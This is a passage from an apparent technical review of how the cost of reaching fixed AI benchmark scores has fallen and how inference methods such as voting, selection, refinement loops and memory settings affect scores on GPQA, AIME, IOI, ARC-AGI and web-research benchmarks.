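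$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \beta_2 t$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $t$ is the date in years. At a fixed score, each year multiplies the price by $e^{\beta_2}$. On GPQA the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, which corresponds to $\beta_2 \approx -1.67$.

The same method gave 11.7 on a practice version of AIME and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. These estimates are imprecise. The 90% interval for GPQA runs from 2.4 to 11.5, and the interval for SWE-bench Verified, which is based on only 13 data points, includes the possibility of no fall.

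All three figures exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. That suits a buyer who always compares all the available models, but it makes the yearly falls look larger. With every model included, they shrink to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

Other estimates are higher. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token at a fixed score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. A newer Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought* by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, counts the number of tokens models use as well as their price, and puts the fall at 13-fold a year. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* covers two coding benchmarks, and its rate is equivalent to a roughly 64-fold fall a year.

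Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, priced a full run of Artificial Analysis's general index. For each of several scores, he tracked the cost of the cheapest model that reached it over time and fitted a trend line. The median trend was a 73-fold fall in cost per year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall using a method that economists apply to computers and microchips. He estimated models' capabilities from 4,605 benchmark scores, then measured how list prices changed from month to month with capability held constant. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year.

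| Estimate | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | A token at fixed capability, across the market | 1.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 5–12× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | A question at a fixed score, cheapest model | 13× |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* | A coding task at a fixed score | about 64× |
| Ruiloba Portilla | A run of a general index at a fixed score | 73× |
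| Epoch AI, 2025 | A token at a fixed score | 9–900× |

### Why the rates disagree

Much of the spread depends on how recently models first reached a given score. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of Epoch AI's 2026 report, gives an average price fall of 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a score, and 32% a quarter two years later. Those rates amount to falls of about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. The report suggests, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

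Gundlach and colleagues saw the same pattern when they sorted models by GPQA score. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. A study that focuses on new record scores will therefore find a faster fall than one that tracks older scores, even if both use the same price data.

The subject has a smaller effect, though not a trivial one. In Epoch AI's report, costs fell 39–43% a quarter on games such as chess puzzles (roughly 7- to 10-fold a year) and 50–52% a quarter on maths (roughly 16- to 19-fold a year).

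Ruiloba Portilla's 73-fold figure depends heavily on how he averaged his lines. When he gave the most weight to the lines with the smallest standard errors, the average yearly fall was about 32,000-fold. It was that large because of a single score threshold, where the starting cost came from o1, an expensive model that produced a lot of text. Without that threshold, the weighted average was 27-fold.

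Zhu's low figure is harder to reconcile with the others. His index covers about 500 models, cheap and expensive, that have both a list price and a capability estimate. This broad coverage can explain at most part of the gap, because the price still fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year when he followed just the cheapest model above a set level of capability.

The period explains some of the gap, because Zhu's index fell only in 2025 and showed no clear movement from January to July 2026. The choice of models probably explains more. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, the fall was about 7-fold, or 21-fold with more weight on heavily used models. Zhu also flagged six of the ten benchmarks that anchor his capability scale as possibly contaminated by training data. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged but cut the yearly fall to around 30%, because the index also depends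 on how far apart the models score.

Nearly all of the fall in Zhu's index came from new models. The prices of models already on the market fell only 7% a year. Usually, a more capable model came out at a price close to that of the model it surpassed.

Price per token and price per task can also part ways. If tokens become 40% cheaper but a newer model writes twice as many of them, the task costs 20% more. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task and couldn't establish a fall or a rise. He had token counts from the summer of 2026 only and had to apply them to every earlier month, so his series could not register a model becoming more or less wordy. (The first version of his paper, from August 2026, did report a result per task, which he withdrew in November.)

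In Gundlach and colleagues' data, per-token prices mostly fell, but the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold per year.

### Left, higher, and sometimes steeper

A fall in the cost of reaching one score shows only that the curve has moved left at that score. To compare whole curves, Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and plotted the average score of the ten best at each token budget. From one half-year to the next, models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks the budget at which scores peaked also grew. The curves' slopes showed no consistent trend, and on AIME they became flatter.

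His curves join different models, so they aren't strictly inference scaling curves. Part of the rise could also come from having more models to choose from in later periods, since the ten best of a hundred will usually beat the ten best of thirty.

McFadyen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each model at a range of budgets. Their clearest result is that later models scored higher at the largest budget tested. Later models also often passed a 5% success rate with fewer tokens. They gained more from each further tenfold increase in budget on some benchmarks but not on others.

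The evidence for steeper curves comes mainly from AISI's cyber-security tasks, where newer models gained more than older ones from large token budgets. AISI summarises each model by its 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. Measured progress was therefore faster at the larger budget, and the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

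AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### Taking out competition and hardware

The price of reaching a given score can fall because sellers accept less profit, chips get cheaper, or reaching that score takes less computation. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to isolate the last cause.

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition keeps companies that host one from charging much more than the hardware costs them. A fall in its price should therefore mostly reflect technical progress. Prices for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA and 4.7-fold on AIME, compared with 5.3-fold and 11.7-fold for all models. The researchers attribute the difference between open and closed models to shrinking margins.

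For hardware, they assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. That is a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43, and they divided the open-weight rates by it. Applying the same steps to their published rates splits the total into three factors that multiply together:

| Factor per year | GPQA | AIME practice test |
|---|---|---|
| Thinner margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
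| All other technical progress | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, the last factor accounts for 70% of the fall on GPQA and 48% on AIME. It is encouraging that two quite different totals leave almost the same remainder. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a separate estimate that energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. That is encouraging too, although that gain covers two years and theirs covers one.

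The figure of 3 is still uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA and 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. It also depends heavily on leaving out models that earlier ones had beaten. When all open-weight models are included, it drops to 1.9 on AIME and 0.85 on GPQA. A factor below 1 means the computation got more expensive.

The hardware factor is also uncertain. For it, Gundlach and colleagues cite *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. Taken literally, that title implies a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.43, which would raise the remainder to about 3.5.

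A larger correction might go the other way. Inference depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. If the same gain occurred in 2024 and 2025 without raising chip prices, the remainder on GPQA would be closer to 1.8 than to 3.2.

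This way of accounting for competition assumes that hosts' profit margins on open-weight models stayed constant. If hosts were also cutting their margins to win customers, some of the price drop credited to technical progress came from those cuts.

### What the remaining threefold consists of

Gundlach and colleagues call the remainder algorithmic progress, which they define broadly to include better training data, new model designs, and distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one).

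*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) interprets the 3.2 more narrowly, as its main measure of inference efficiency. It attributes the much larger falls in raw prices partly to distillation and to overtraining, which means training a small model on far more text than usual. But both make a model cheaper to run at a given score, and Gundlach's calculation doesn't remove their effect, so the 3.2 still includes it.

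Overtraining may be a large part of it. The Chinchilla rule from 2022, named after the model DeepMind used to test it, gives the model size that makes the best use of a given training budget. Ruiloba Portilla found that actual models have been shrinking relative to that size by a factor of 0.58 a year. For a fixed training budget, this means about 1.7 times fewer operations per token each year. If this didn't reduce accuracy, it would account for nearly half of the 3.2, measured on a logarithmic scale. But it does reduce accuracy somewhat, and training budgets have grown, so the true share is uncertain.

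This kind of saving moves compute from inference to training. Ruiloba Portilla's GPQA data show how much one can replace the other. To score 70%, models trained with about $10^{24}$ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about $10^{25}$ needed 111,300. Ten times as much training reduced the tokens needed by a factor of 14. (He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two counts differ by about 1.2.) Someone who sees only the price of an answer would record a 14-fold gain in efficiency and miss the extra training compute.

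Model design also matters. Among open-weight models, mixture-of-experts models offered the best value at most medium and high prices in November 2025, while dense models seemed to level off at about 60% on GPQA. But the mixture-of-experts models were also newer and probably had better training data, so Gundlach and colleagues don't attribute the whole advantage to design.

Shorter reasoning has contributed in some cases, as the earlier first successes in McFadyen's results suggest. But it can't be the general explanation, because the average cost of running these benchmarks stayed flat or rose while models wrote longer chains of thought.

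Inference methods such as voting, best-of-n and search hardly affect this measurement. Epoch AI often runs a benchmark 8 to 16 times per model, and Gundlach and colleagues divide the tokens by the number of runs, so the result describes one answer to each question rather than a vote among several. Only methods that a company runs internally, and the harness on SWE-bench Verified, could affect it. Almost all of the threefold gain therefore comes from the underlying models and the software that serves them. Part of that gain comes from training models to do reasoning that they once needed a prompt for.

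### One model, methods from different years

To measure progress in inference methods directly, one would run each year's best methods on the same model and benchmark with the same compute. Published experiments cover only parts of this comparison. Each row below compares methods on the same model and questions with roughly the same compute. The figures come from the work of Huang, Montgomery, Fu, and Nguyen and Trinh discussed earlier.

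| Year | Model and benchmark | Budget | Older or simpler method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 9 responses | Vote, 88.2% | Debate, 83.0% |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | 32 answers | Vote, 66.6% | Vote with a small scorer, 69.1% |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 512 answers | Vote, 97.0% | Most confident tenth, 99.9% |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 512 answers | Vote, 92.9% | Most confident tenth, 88.9% |
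| 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B, ARC-AGI-2 | 12 minutes of an L4 per puzzle | First procedure, 26.8% | Tuned procedure, 44.0% |

In these maths tests, three years of work on choosing among answers improved on voting by at most about 3 points, and the newer method did worse in two of the four comparisons. The ARC-AGI-2 gain is far larger, but its baseline was a system that used the time limit poorly rather than the best method of an earlier year. The result suggests that an untuned system can waste a great deal of compute, but it doesn't show that the best available method has improved.

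Savings in compute give a rough upper limit on the yearly rate of improvement. Compared with plain voting, which dates from 2022, stopping a vote early (2023) reduced the number of samples 3.3-fold on average, and prefix consistency (2026) reduced the number of tokens by a median of 4.6-fold and at best 21-fold. These factors can't be multiplied together because they share the same baseline. Over four years, a 4.6-fold saving works out to about 1.5-fold a year, and a 21-fold saving to about 2.1-fold.

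These are upper limits because the comparisons favour the newer methods. The 4.6-fold figure applies only to someone who wants nearly all the accuracy a very large vote can give, and someone who takes one answer per question gains nothing.

The improvement in voting would come on top of Gundlach's figures, because those describe single answers. If the two multiply, someone who used large votes throughout would have seen costs on GPQA fall about 7.8-fold a year instead of 5.3-fold. Better voting would account for about a fifth of the total decline on a logarithmic scale, or just under a third with the best-case figure.

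### More spending, or larger tasks?

Scores can also rise without the curve moving if developers let models use more compute. Toby Ord attributes much of the progress since the first reasoning models to this. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use, but it pays for inference each time. Gains from more inference therefore make each answer more expensive, and at some point an AI system would cost more than a person doing the same work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites Ord's finding that extra inference brings sharply diminishing returns on the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents.

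Gundlach and colleagues' GPQA data partly support Ord. In their fitted trend, a score of 50% rises to about 79% in a year, but only to about 66% when the cost of the run is held fixed. Roughly half of the progress, measured in log-odds, was therefore associated with higher spending. On the AIME practice test and SWE-bench Verified, holding cost fixed slowed progress by only 15% to 20%.

Even the GPQA result depends on which models are sampled. It comes from models that offered the best value when they were released. Among the seven models that successively held the GPQA record, holding cost fixed made no difference to the trend, though seven models are too few to be conclusive.

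In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt objects to the usual reading of such figures. He points out that a model may use more compute because it is doing a bigger task, just as a person charges more for a week's work than for an hour's. He would call it inference scaling only when the model's cost rises relative to the cost of having a person do the same task.

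Greenblatt pictures each model as having a range of task lengths over which its costs grow in proportion to human time. Beyond that range, returns get much worse, and doubling the task length might take eight times as much compute. A better model extends the proportional range. This kind of progress raises the total cost but leaves AI just as cheap relative to people, and it can continue without AI ever costing as much as a human. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was like this, though he allows for exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He illustrates the argument with invented data.

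AISI's cyber-security results allow a rough check. At the current frontier, raising the token budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthens the time horizon about 7-fold, from about 2 hours to about 14. Tokens per hour of human work rise nearly threefold, from about 1.3 million to 3.6 million. The 7-fold gain falls between the 20-fold gain expected in Greenblatt's proportional range and the 2.7-fold gain expected in his example of poor returns. On a logarithmic scale, longer tasks account for about two thirds of the extra compute, and using more tokens per hour of work accounts for the rest.

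The evidence on progress over time seems more favorable to Greenblatt. AISI fixed the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task and still found that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, so a higher cap can't have caused the increase. But newer models may have used more of the allowance than older ones, and their tokens may have cost more.

Whether AI costs rise faster than human wages as tasks get longer depends on how quickly the compute needed grows with task length. AISI looked at the cheapest successful run on each of 289 cyber-security and software tasks and found a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If that describes tokens as a function of human time, a task 60 times as long needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens, so token use grows no faster than task length. But AISI also says that a one-minute task takes roughly thousands of tokens and an hour-long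 task takes millions. That would be around a thousand times as many tokens for a task 60 times as long, and costs would then rise faster than human wages, as Ord fears.

Neither account explains the rising cost of record scores on exams. A GPQA question takes a person as long to answer in 2025 as it did in 2024, so a more expensive record on GPQA means more spending per hour of human work, except to the extent that the newly solved questions are the ones that take people longest.

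Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues, in reply to Ord, that high inference costs don't last, because the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also questions his estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning, which he took from OpenAI's original chart for o1. It concedes that the decline may slow, because very small models might never become capable agents, and that benchmarks overstate the ability of distilled models, which tend to be more brittle in other uses. If a new record costs 18 times as much to run as the last one (the top of Gundlach's range), its cost would take about 15 months to fall to the previous record's level at a 10-fold yearly decline, and almost 22 months at a 5-fold decline.

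## Do the gains survive when the underlying model improves?

On ARC-AGI-2, new models without an outside harness have matched the best scores achieved with one within a few months, at lower cost. These results don't show whether the same harness would also help the new model. In the few cases tested, such methods mostly still helped newer models.

A method's gain can disappear because the benchmark is nearly solved, leaving few errors to correct, or because the new model has been trained to do the extra work without being prompted. On harder problems, the gain may persist. Measuring the gain in points of accuracy is a poor way to distinguish these outcomes.

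### Counting the errors that remain

Let $a_0$ be the accuracy without a method and $a_1$ the accuracy with it. The share of the remaining errors that the method removes is

$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% removes a quarter of the errors, while the smaller gain from 96% to 99% removes three quarters.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports semi-private scores on both ARC-AGI benchmarks for a system Land built around GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The table compares the system with GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest plain model the paper cites.

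| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 Pro | Land's system | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | 94.5% | 4.0 points | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% | 72.9% | 18.7 points | 41% |

The system removes the same share of errors on both benchmarks, although it seems to help almost five times as much on the harder one when the gain is measured in percentage points. The ARC-AGI-1 figure is uncertain because a gain of 4 points on 100 puzzles is only four puzzles.

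When scores are near 100%, some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes in the benchmark. *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found mistakes in 10 of 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect system could score as low as 95%. In that case, a method that raised the score from 90% to 94% would have removed 80% of the errors it could remove, instead of the 40% that the formula gives.

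### Programming contests and the case for absorption

The best-known example of absorption comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Contestants attempt six problems, each worth 100 points and divided into subtasks, and may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

For the 2024 contest, OpenAI trained a version of o1 called o1-ioi and built an elaborate selection procedure around it. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the steps:

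1. Split each problem into its subtasks and sample 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write random test inputs, along with programs that check whether the inputs are valid.
3. Run every program on the inputs and group together those that give identical outputs.
4. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. Lower a group's rank each time one of its programs is submitted.
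5. Submit up to 50 programs, starting with the hardest subtasks.

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems with a much simpler procedure. It sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most inference compute. The first four rows below show the results.

| Contest | Model | Programs submitted per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi | 50 at random | 156 |
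| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi | 50 by the full procedure | 213 |
| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi | 10,000, ignoring the limit | 362 |
| IOI 2024 | o3 | 50 with the most compute | 396 |
| IOI 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 50 at random | 300 |
| IOI 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 50 with the longest reasoning | 277 |
| IOI 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 50 by clustering and a tournament | 447 |

A gold medal in 2024 required about 360 points, so o3 reached gold without the hand-built procedure. It had also learned to do part of that procedure itself. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared its outputs with those of the faster one.

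This shows that o3 didn't need the procedure to win gold. The procedure might still have raised o3's score, but OpenAI didn't report a score with it. The result still depended on sampling a thousand programs per problem and choosing 50, which is itself an inference method.

The lower rows come from Samadi, Ficek and colleagues' *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025). They drew 5,000 programs per subtask from gpt-oss-120b, itself a reasoning model, and grouped them much as OpenAI had. The model then compared representatives of the groups in pairs, and groups with more wins came first in the submission order. This method scored 147 points more than random selection and passed the gold threshold of 438. It recovered about half of the points that random selection missed, compared with 13% for OpenAI's procedure with o1-ioi a year earlier.

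The simple rule that worked for o3, submitting the programs with the longest reasoning, did worse here than choosing at random. Length helped only in picking each group's representative, where it scored 447, compared with 406 for a random choice. So training had made elaborate selection unnecessary for o3, but a developer with a different reasoning model still had a lot to gain from it. The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI went on to enter IOI 2025 with general-purpose models and a much lighter harness than in 2024.

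### A larger model that gained more from feedback

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) tested one refinement method on two models. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the software submits ten that behave differently. The contest's grader returns a score for each subtask. The next prompt includes the best scores so far and three earlier programs, chosen to help the model keep the progress it has made and to help with subtasks it hasn't yet solved.

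The smaller model uses 3 billion parameters per token and the larger one 55 billion. With a single program per problem, they scored almost the same on IOI 2025, at 48.5% and 50.7% of the available points. Five rounds of refinement separated them:

| Model | After round 1 | After round 5 | Gain | Missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 360.6 | 468.2 | 107.6 | 45% |
| Larger | 343.9 | 502.0 | 158.1 | 62% |

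The larger model started lower, so it had more room to improve, but it also recovered a larger share of what was missing. Ficek and colleagues attribute this to a better pool of programs and better use of the feedback. (The two models' training differed too, since only the smaller one had reinforcement learning on contest problems.)

The kind of feedback also mattered. The ICPC, a contest for university teams, reports only whether a program passes. On its 12 problems, refinement raised the average number solved from 8.6 to 9.4 for the smaller model and from 9.0 to 9.6 for the larger one. Both scores levelled off within about three rounds.

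Both models had learned to use the refinement loop during training, which included examples of a stronger model improving an earlier solution. If they had absorbed the loop's gains instead, the loop would have become unnecessary.

Ficek and colleagues then ran an adapted system during IOI 2026, under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4, above the top contestant's 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised. It used up to 760 Nvidia GB300 processors, so the system had the same time as the contestants but not the same resources.

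### Ordinary models with large budgets

Even if training can absorb an inference method, inference compute may not make up for missing training. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Think Deep, Think Fast* with pairs of related models, such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and a version of it that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. Even with very large budgets for voting, revision and other methods, the model without that training stayed well behind.

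At very small budgets, an ordinary model with an inference method could still be more accurate than a reasoning model, because a reasoning model needs enough compute for its chain of thought. When Wang and colleagues cut that chain short and made the reasoning model answer, its accuracy fell sharply, and with extreme cuts it fell below that of the ordinary models.

In the same experiments, sequential revision beat voting on every task for the ordinary Llama model, but almost every method did worse than voting for the version trained to reason. This is a small example of absorption. A model that already rechecks its work in its chain of thought may gain little from being told to recheck it. The evidence is thin because the cost of revision limited those tests to one run each, and because voting also beat most methods for another ordinary model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

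### How long a lead lasted on ARC-AGI-2

The start-up Poetiq builds harnesses around other companies' models. Its ARC-AGI system has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, checks the result and prompts the model for corrections. It then combines several independent runs.

TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq announced its result on 20 November 2025 and that ARC Prize later verified it at 54%, for $30.57 per puzzle. The underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 31% by itself for $0.81 per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). Poetiq's harness therefore removed a third of the errors at about 38 times the cost.

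Land's system generates varied candidate answers by presenting the puzzle as text, as an image or as a programming task. It collects up to 29 candidates, but stops early if the first ones agree. Each of three judges then reads all the candidates' reasoning together and gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. The two answers with the most points become the system's two attempts. On the public puzzles, the judges got seven more test cases right than a majority vote would have, and accounted for 13% of the system's total cost.

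The next table sets both systems against plain models, using the costs and dates given earlier for the ARC-AGI series.

| Harness and score | Cost per puzzle | Plain model that matched it | Date | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq, 54% | $30.57 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% | December 2025 | $15.72 |
| Land, 72.9% | $38.99 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% | By February 2026 | $13.62 |
| Land, 72.9% | $38.99 | GPT-5.4, 74.0% | March 2026 | $1–2 |

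(Land lists Gemini 3 Pro as a plain model with 54.0%, but that appears to be Poetiq's score.)

GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's result for about half the cost in the same month that ARC Prize verified that result. Land's lead can't have lasted much longer. Anyone who built a harness only to hold the record would have quickly lost their investment.

The method outlasted the record. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq had moved its system to GPT-5.2 by late December. The company says the system scored 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 per puzzle, after changes to the prompt and code but no special training. IntuitionLabs lists the ordinary GPT-5.2 at 52.9%.

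The 22-point gap is only a rough guide, because Poetiq used public puzzles and the two GPT-5.2 settings may differ. Land's system scored 76.1% on the public puzzles and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. If Poetiq's score would drop by a similar amount on the semi-private puzzles, most of its gain was real.

Harnesses now have less room to raise scores on ARC-AGI-2, where Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026. A harness that removed 41% of its errors, as Land's did for GPT-5.2 Pro, would add about 4 points, or five puzzles out of 120.

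### When the method moves inside the product

ARC Prize expects general versions of these refinement loops to move "behind the API", so that customers buy them as part of the model. Google already sells a mode of this kind, Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI's Pro models may also make hidden parallel attempts.

Such modes haven't always beaten outside harnesses. In its first result on ARC-AGI-2, Deep Think made about a fifth fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro at 95 times the cost, while Poetiq made a third fewer for less than half of Deep Think's price. GPT-5.2 Pro scored only 1.3 points above the ordinary GPT-5.2, a difference of one or two puzzles.

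A customer who takes a vote among answers from a mode that already votes internally should expect a smaller gain, because those answers will agree more often, including when they are wrong. Voting is still being used in this case, but measurements of "the model" now include its effect.

### The same methods on two search agents

Zhao and colleagues provide a cleaner test of whether the gains persist, because they applied the same methods to a weaker and a stronger model on the same questions. Their own method, FineVerify, breaks a question into separate conditions and searches for evidence on each. It scores each candidate answer by the share of conditions that the evidence supports. If an answer meets all of them, the system stops and returns it.

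The table gives average accuracy over four web-research benchmarks, with four attempts per question. The shares of errors removed are relative to a single attempt.

| Method | GPT-5-mini | Errors removed | Gemini 3 Flash | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 59.2% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Majority voting | 60.1% | 2% | 73.1% | 6% |
| Best-of-n | 65.8% | 16% | 75.5% | 15% |
| Merging the answers | 66.3% | 17% | 76.8% | 19% |
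| FineVerify | 67.4% | 20% | 76.9% | 20% |

Best-of-n beat voting by 5.7 points on GPT-5-mini but by only 2.4 on Gemini 3 Flash, so the value of selection seems to have more than halved. But best-of-n removed nearly the same share of single-attempt errors on both models. Its lead shrank mainly because voting did better on the stronger model. (This version of best-of-n picks the answer in which the model states the most confidence, so it needs no trained verifier.)

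FineVerify removed a fifth of the errors on each model. Zhao and colleagues also report how often each method chose correctly when a right answer was available, which implies coverage of about 74% for GPT-5-mini and 82% for Gemini 3 Flash. On both models, three further attempts produced a right answer for a little over a third of the questions that a single attempt got wrong, and FineVerify corrected just over half of those errors.

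On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5-mini's accuracy kept rising with more attempts, from 49.5% with one to 70.0% with 16, while accuracy with voting barely improved. With 12 attempts and the checks on them, GPT-5-mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.

These two models come from different companies, so comparing them is a substitute for comparing successive generations of one model. The researchers had also used FineVerify to find mistakes in the BrowseComp-Plus answer key and then corrected them, which may favour FineVerify slightly on that benchmark. They report results on a separate, uncorrected set of questions as a check.

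### Memory settings on ARC-AGI-3

A harness can matter even more when a model has to act over many turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) looks at why GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on the benchmark's games. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again on every turn, and in longer games it had to do so from an incomplete record.

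OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises older material. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. Few methods both improve accuracy and reduce compute. This one did because the original setup made the model repeat work.

The headline comparison with Claude Opus 5 is less reliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but those scores come from different sets of games. In a response reported in the article, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report them along with the cost, but not harnesses designed for the benchmark.

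The later GPT-6 Astra didn't make the settings redundant. ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private games with its Standard harness and with a Provider Adapter harness, which retains reasoning and uses compaction:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
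| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At max effort, the second harness added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. On the public and semi-private games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level, the second harness used 49% fewer tokens, a compute multiplier of about 2.

In the same table, raising the effort from low to max adds 45 points with the Standard harness but only 0.6 with the Provider Adapter, because with the adapter the model nearly solves the benchmark even at low effort.

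OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in context. The settings therefore restore the conditions the model was trained in, unlike a vote or a verifier added afterwards. Better training of this kind can make a model depend more on a harness that matches those conditions.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow the samples?

Sampling methods depend on the model producing different answers. Reinforcement learning makes successful approaches more likely, which could leave fewer alternatives for a verifier to choose from.

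Consider a model that solves problem A on 30% of tries and problem B on 2%. Suppose that training raises A to 90%, but the approach it reinforces doesn't work on B, which falls to 0.1%. Average coverage over the two problems is then:

| Samples | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 200 | 99% | 59% |

The trained model does much better than it did before training when it gives one answer, but much worse when it gives 200. This loss would hardly affect voting, since an answer with 2% of the votes rarely wins, but it would matter a lot to someone who has a reliable test for right answers.

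A common training method can produce this pattern. Ficek and colleagues gave their smaller model 16 attempts at each problem and rewarded only complete solutions. A problem affects the training only if some attempts succeed and others fail. Problem B has a 2% success rate, so all 16 attempts would fail 72% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from them.

Their results don't show such narrowing. Before the contest training, the smaller model scored 130 points on IOI 2025 with one program per problem and 272 with the best of 200. Afterwards it scored 291 and 461, so the gain from sampling grew from 142 points to 170. But this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, which contributed only 11 of the 161 points gained with one program. The rest came from imitating a stronger model's solutions, which can teach a model approaches it would never have found by itself.

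Reasoning models also differ in how much they gain from extra samples. Samadi and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking beat the much smaller gpt-oss-20b on IOI 2025 problems when each generated only a few programs, but gained less as the number grew. One possible reason is that its programs were less varied, though the two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to reinforcement learning. Comparing models at the number of samples one plans to draw is safer than comparing single answers, because the ranking may change with more samples.

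### Training a model that will be sampled many times

The studies discussed so far apply inference methods to models that have already been trained. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how to train a model when the developer already knows that users will sample it repeatedly.

For a model with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens and sampled $k$ times, their first formula predicts the loss, a measure of error in which lower is better:

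$$L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

The first three terms come from the Chinchilla rule, and the last represents the benefit of more samples. The exponents and the capital letters other than $N$ and $D$ are constants fitted to data. Training takes about $6ND$ operations and sampling takes $2Nk$ per token, with a separate budget for each.

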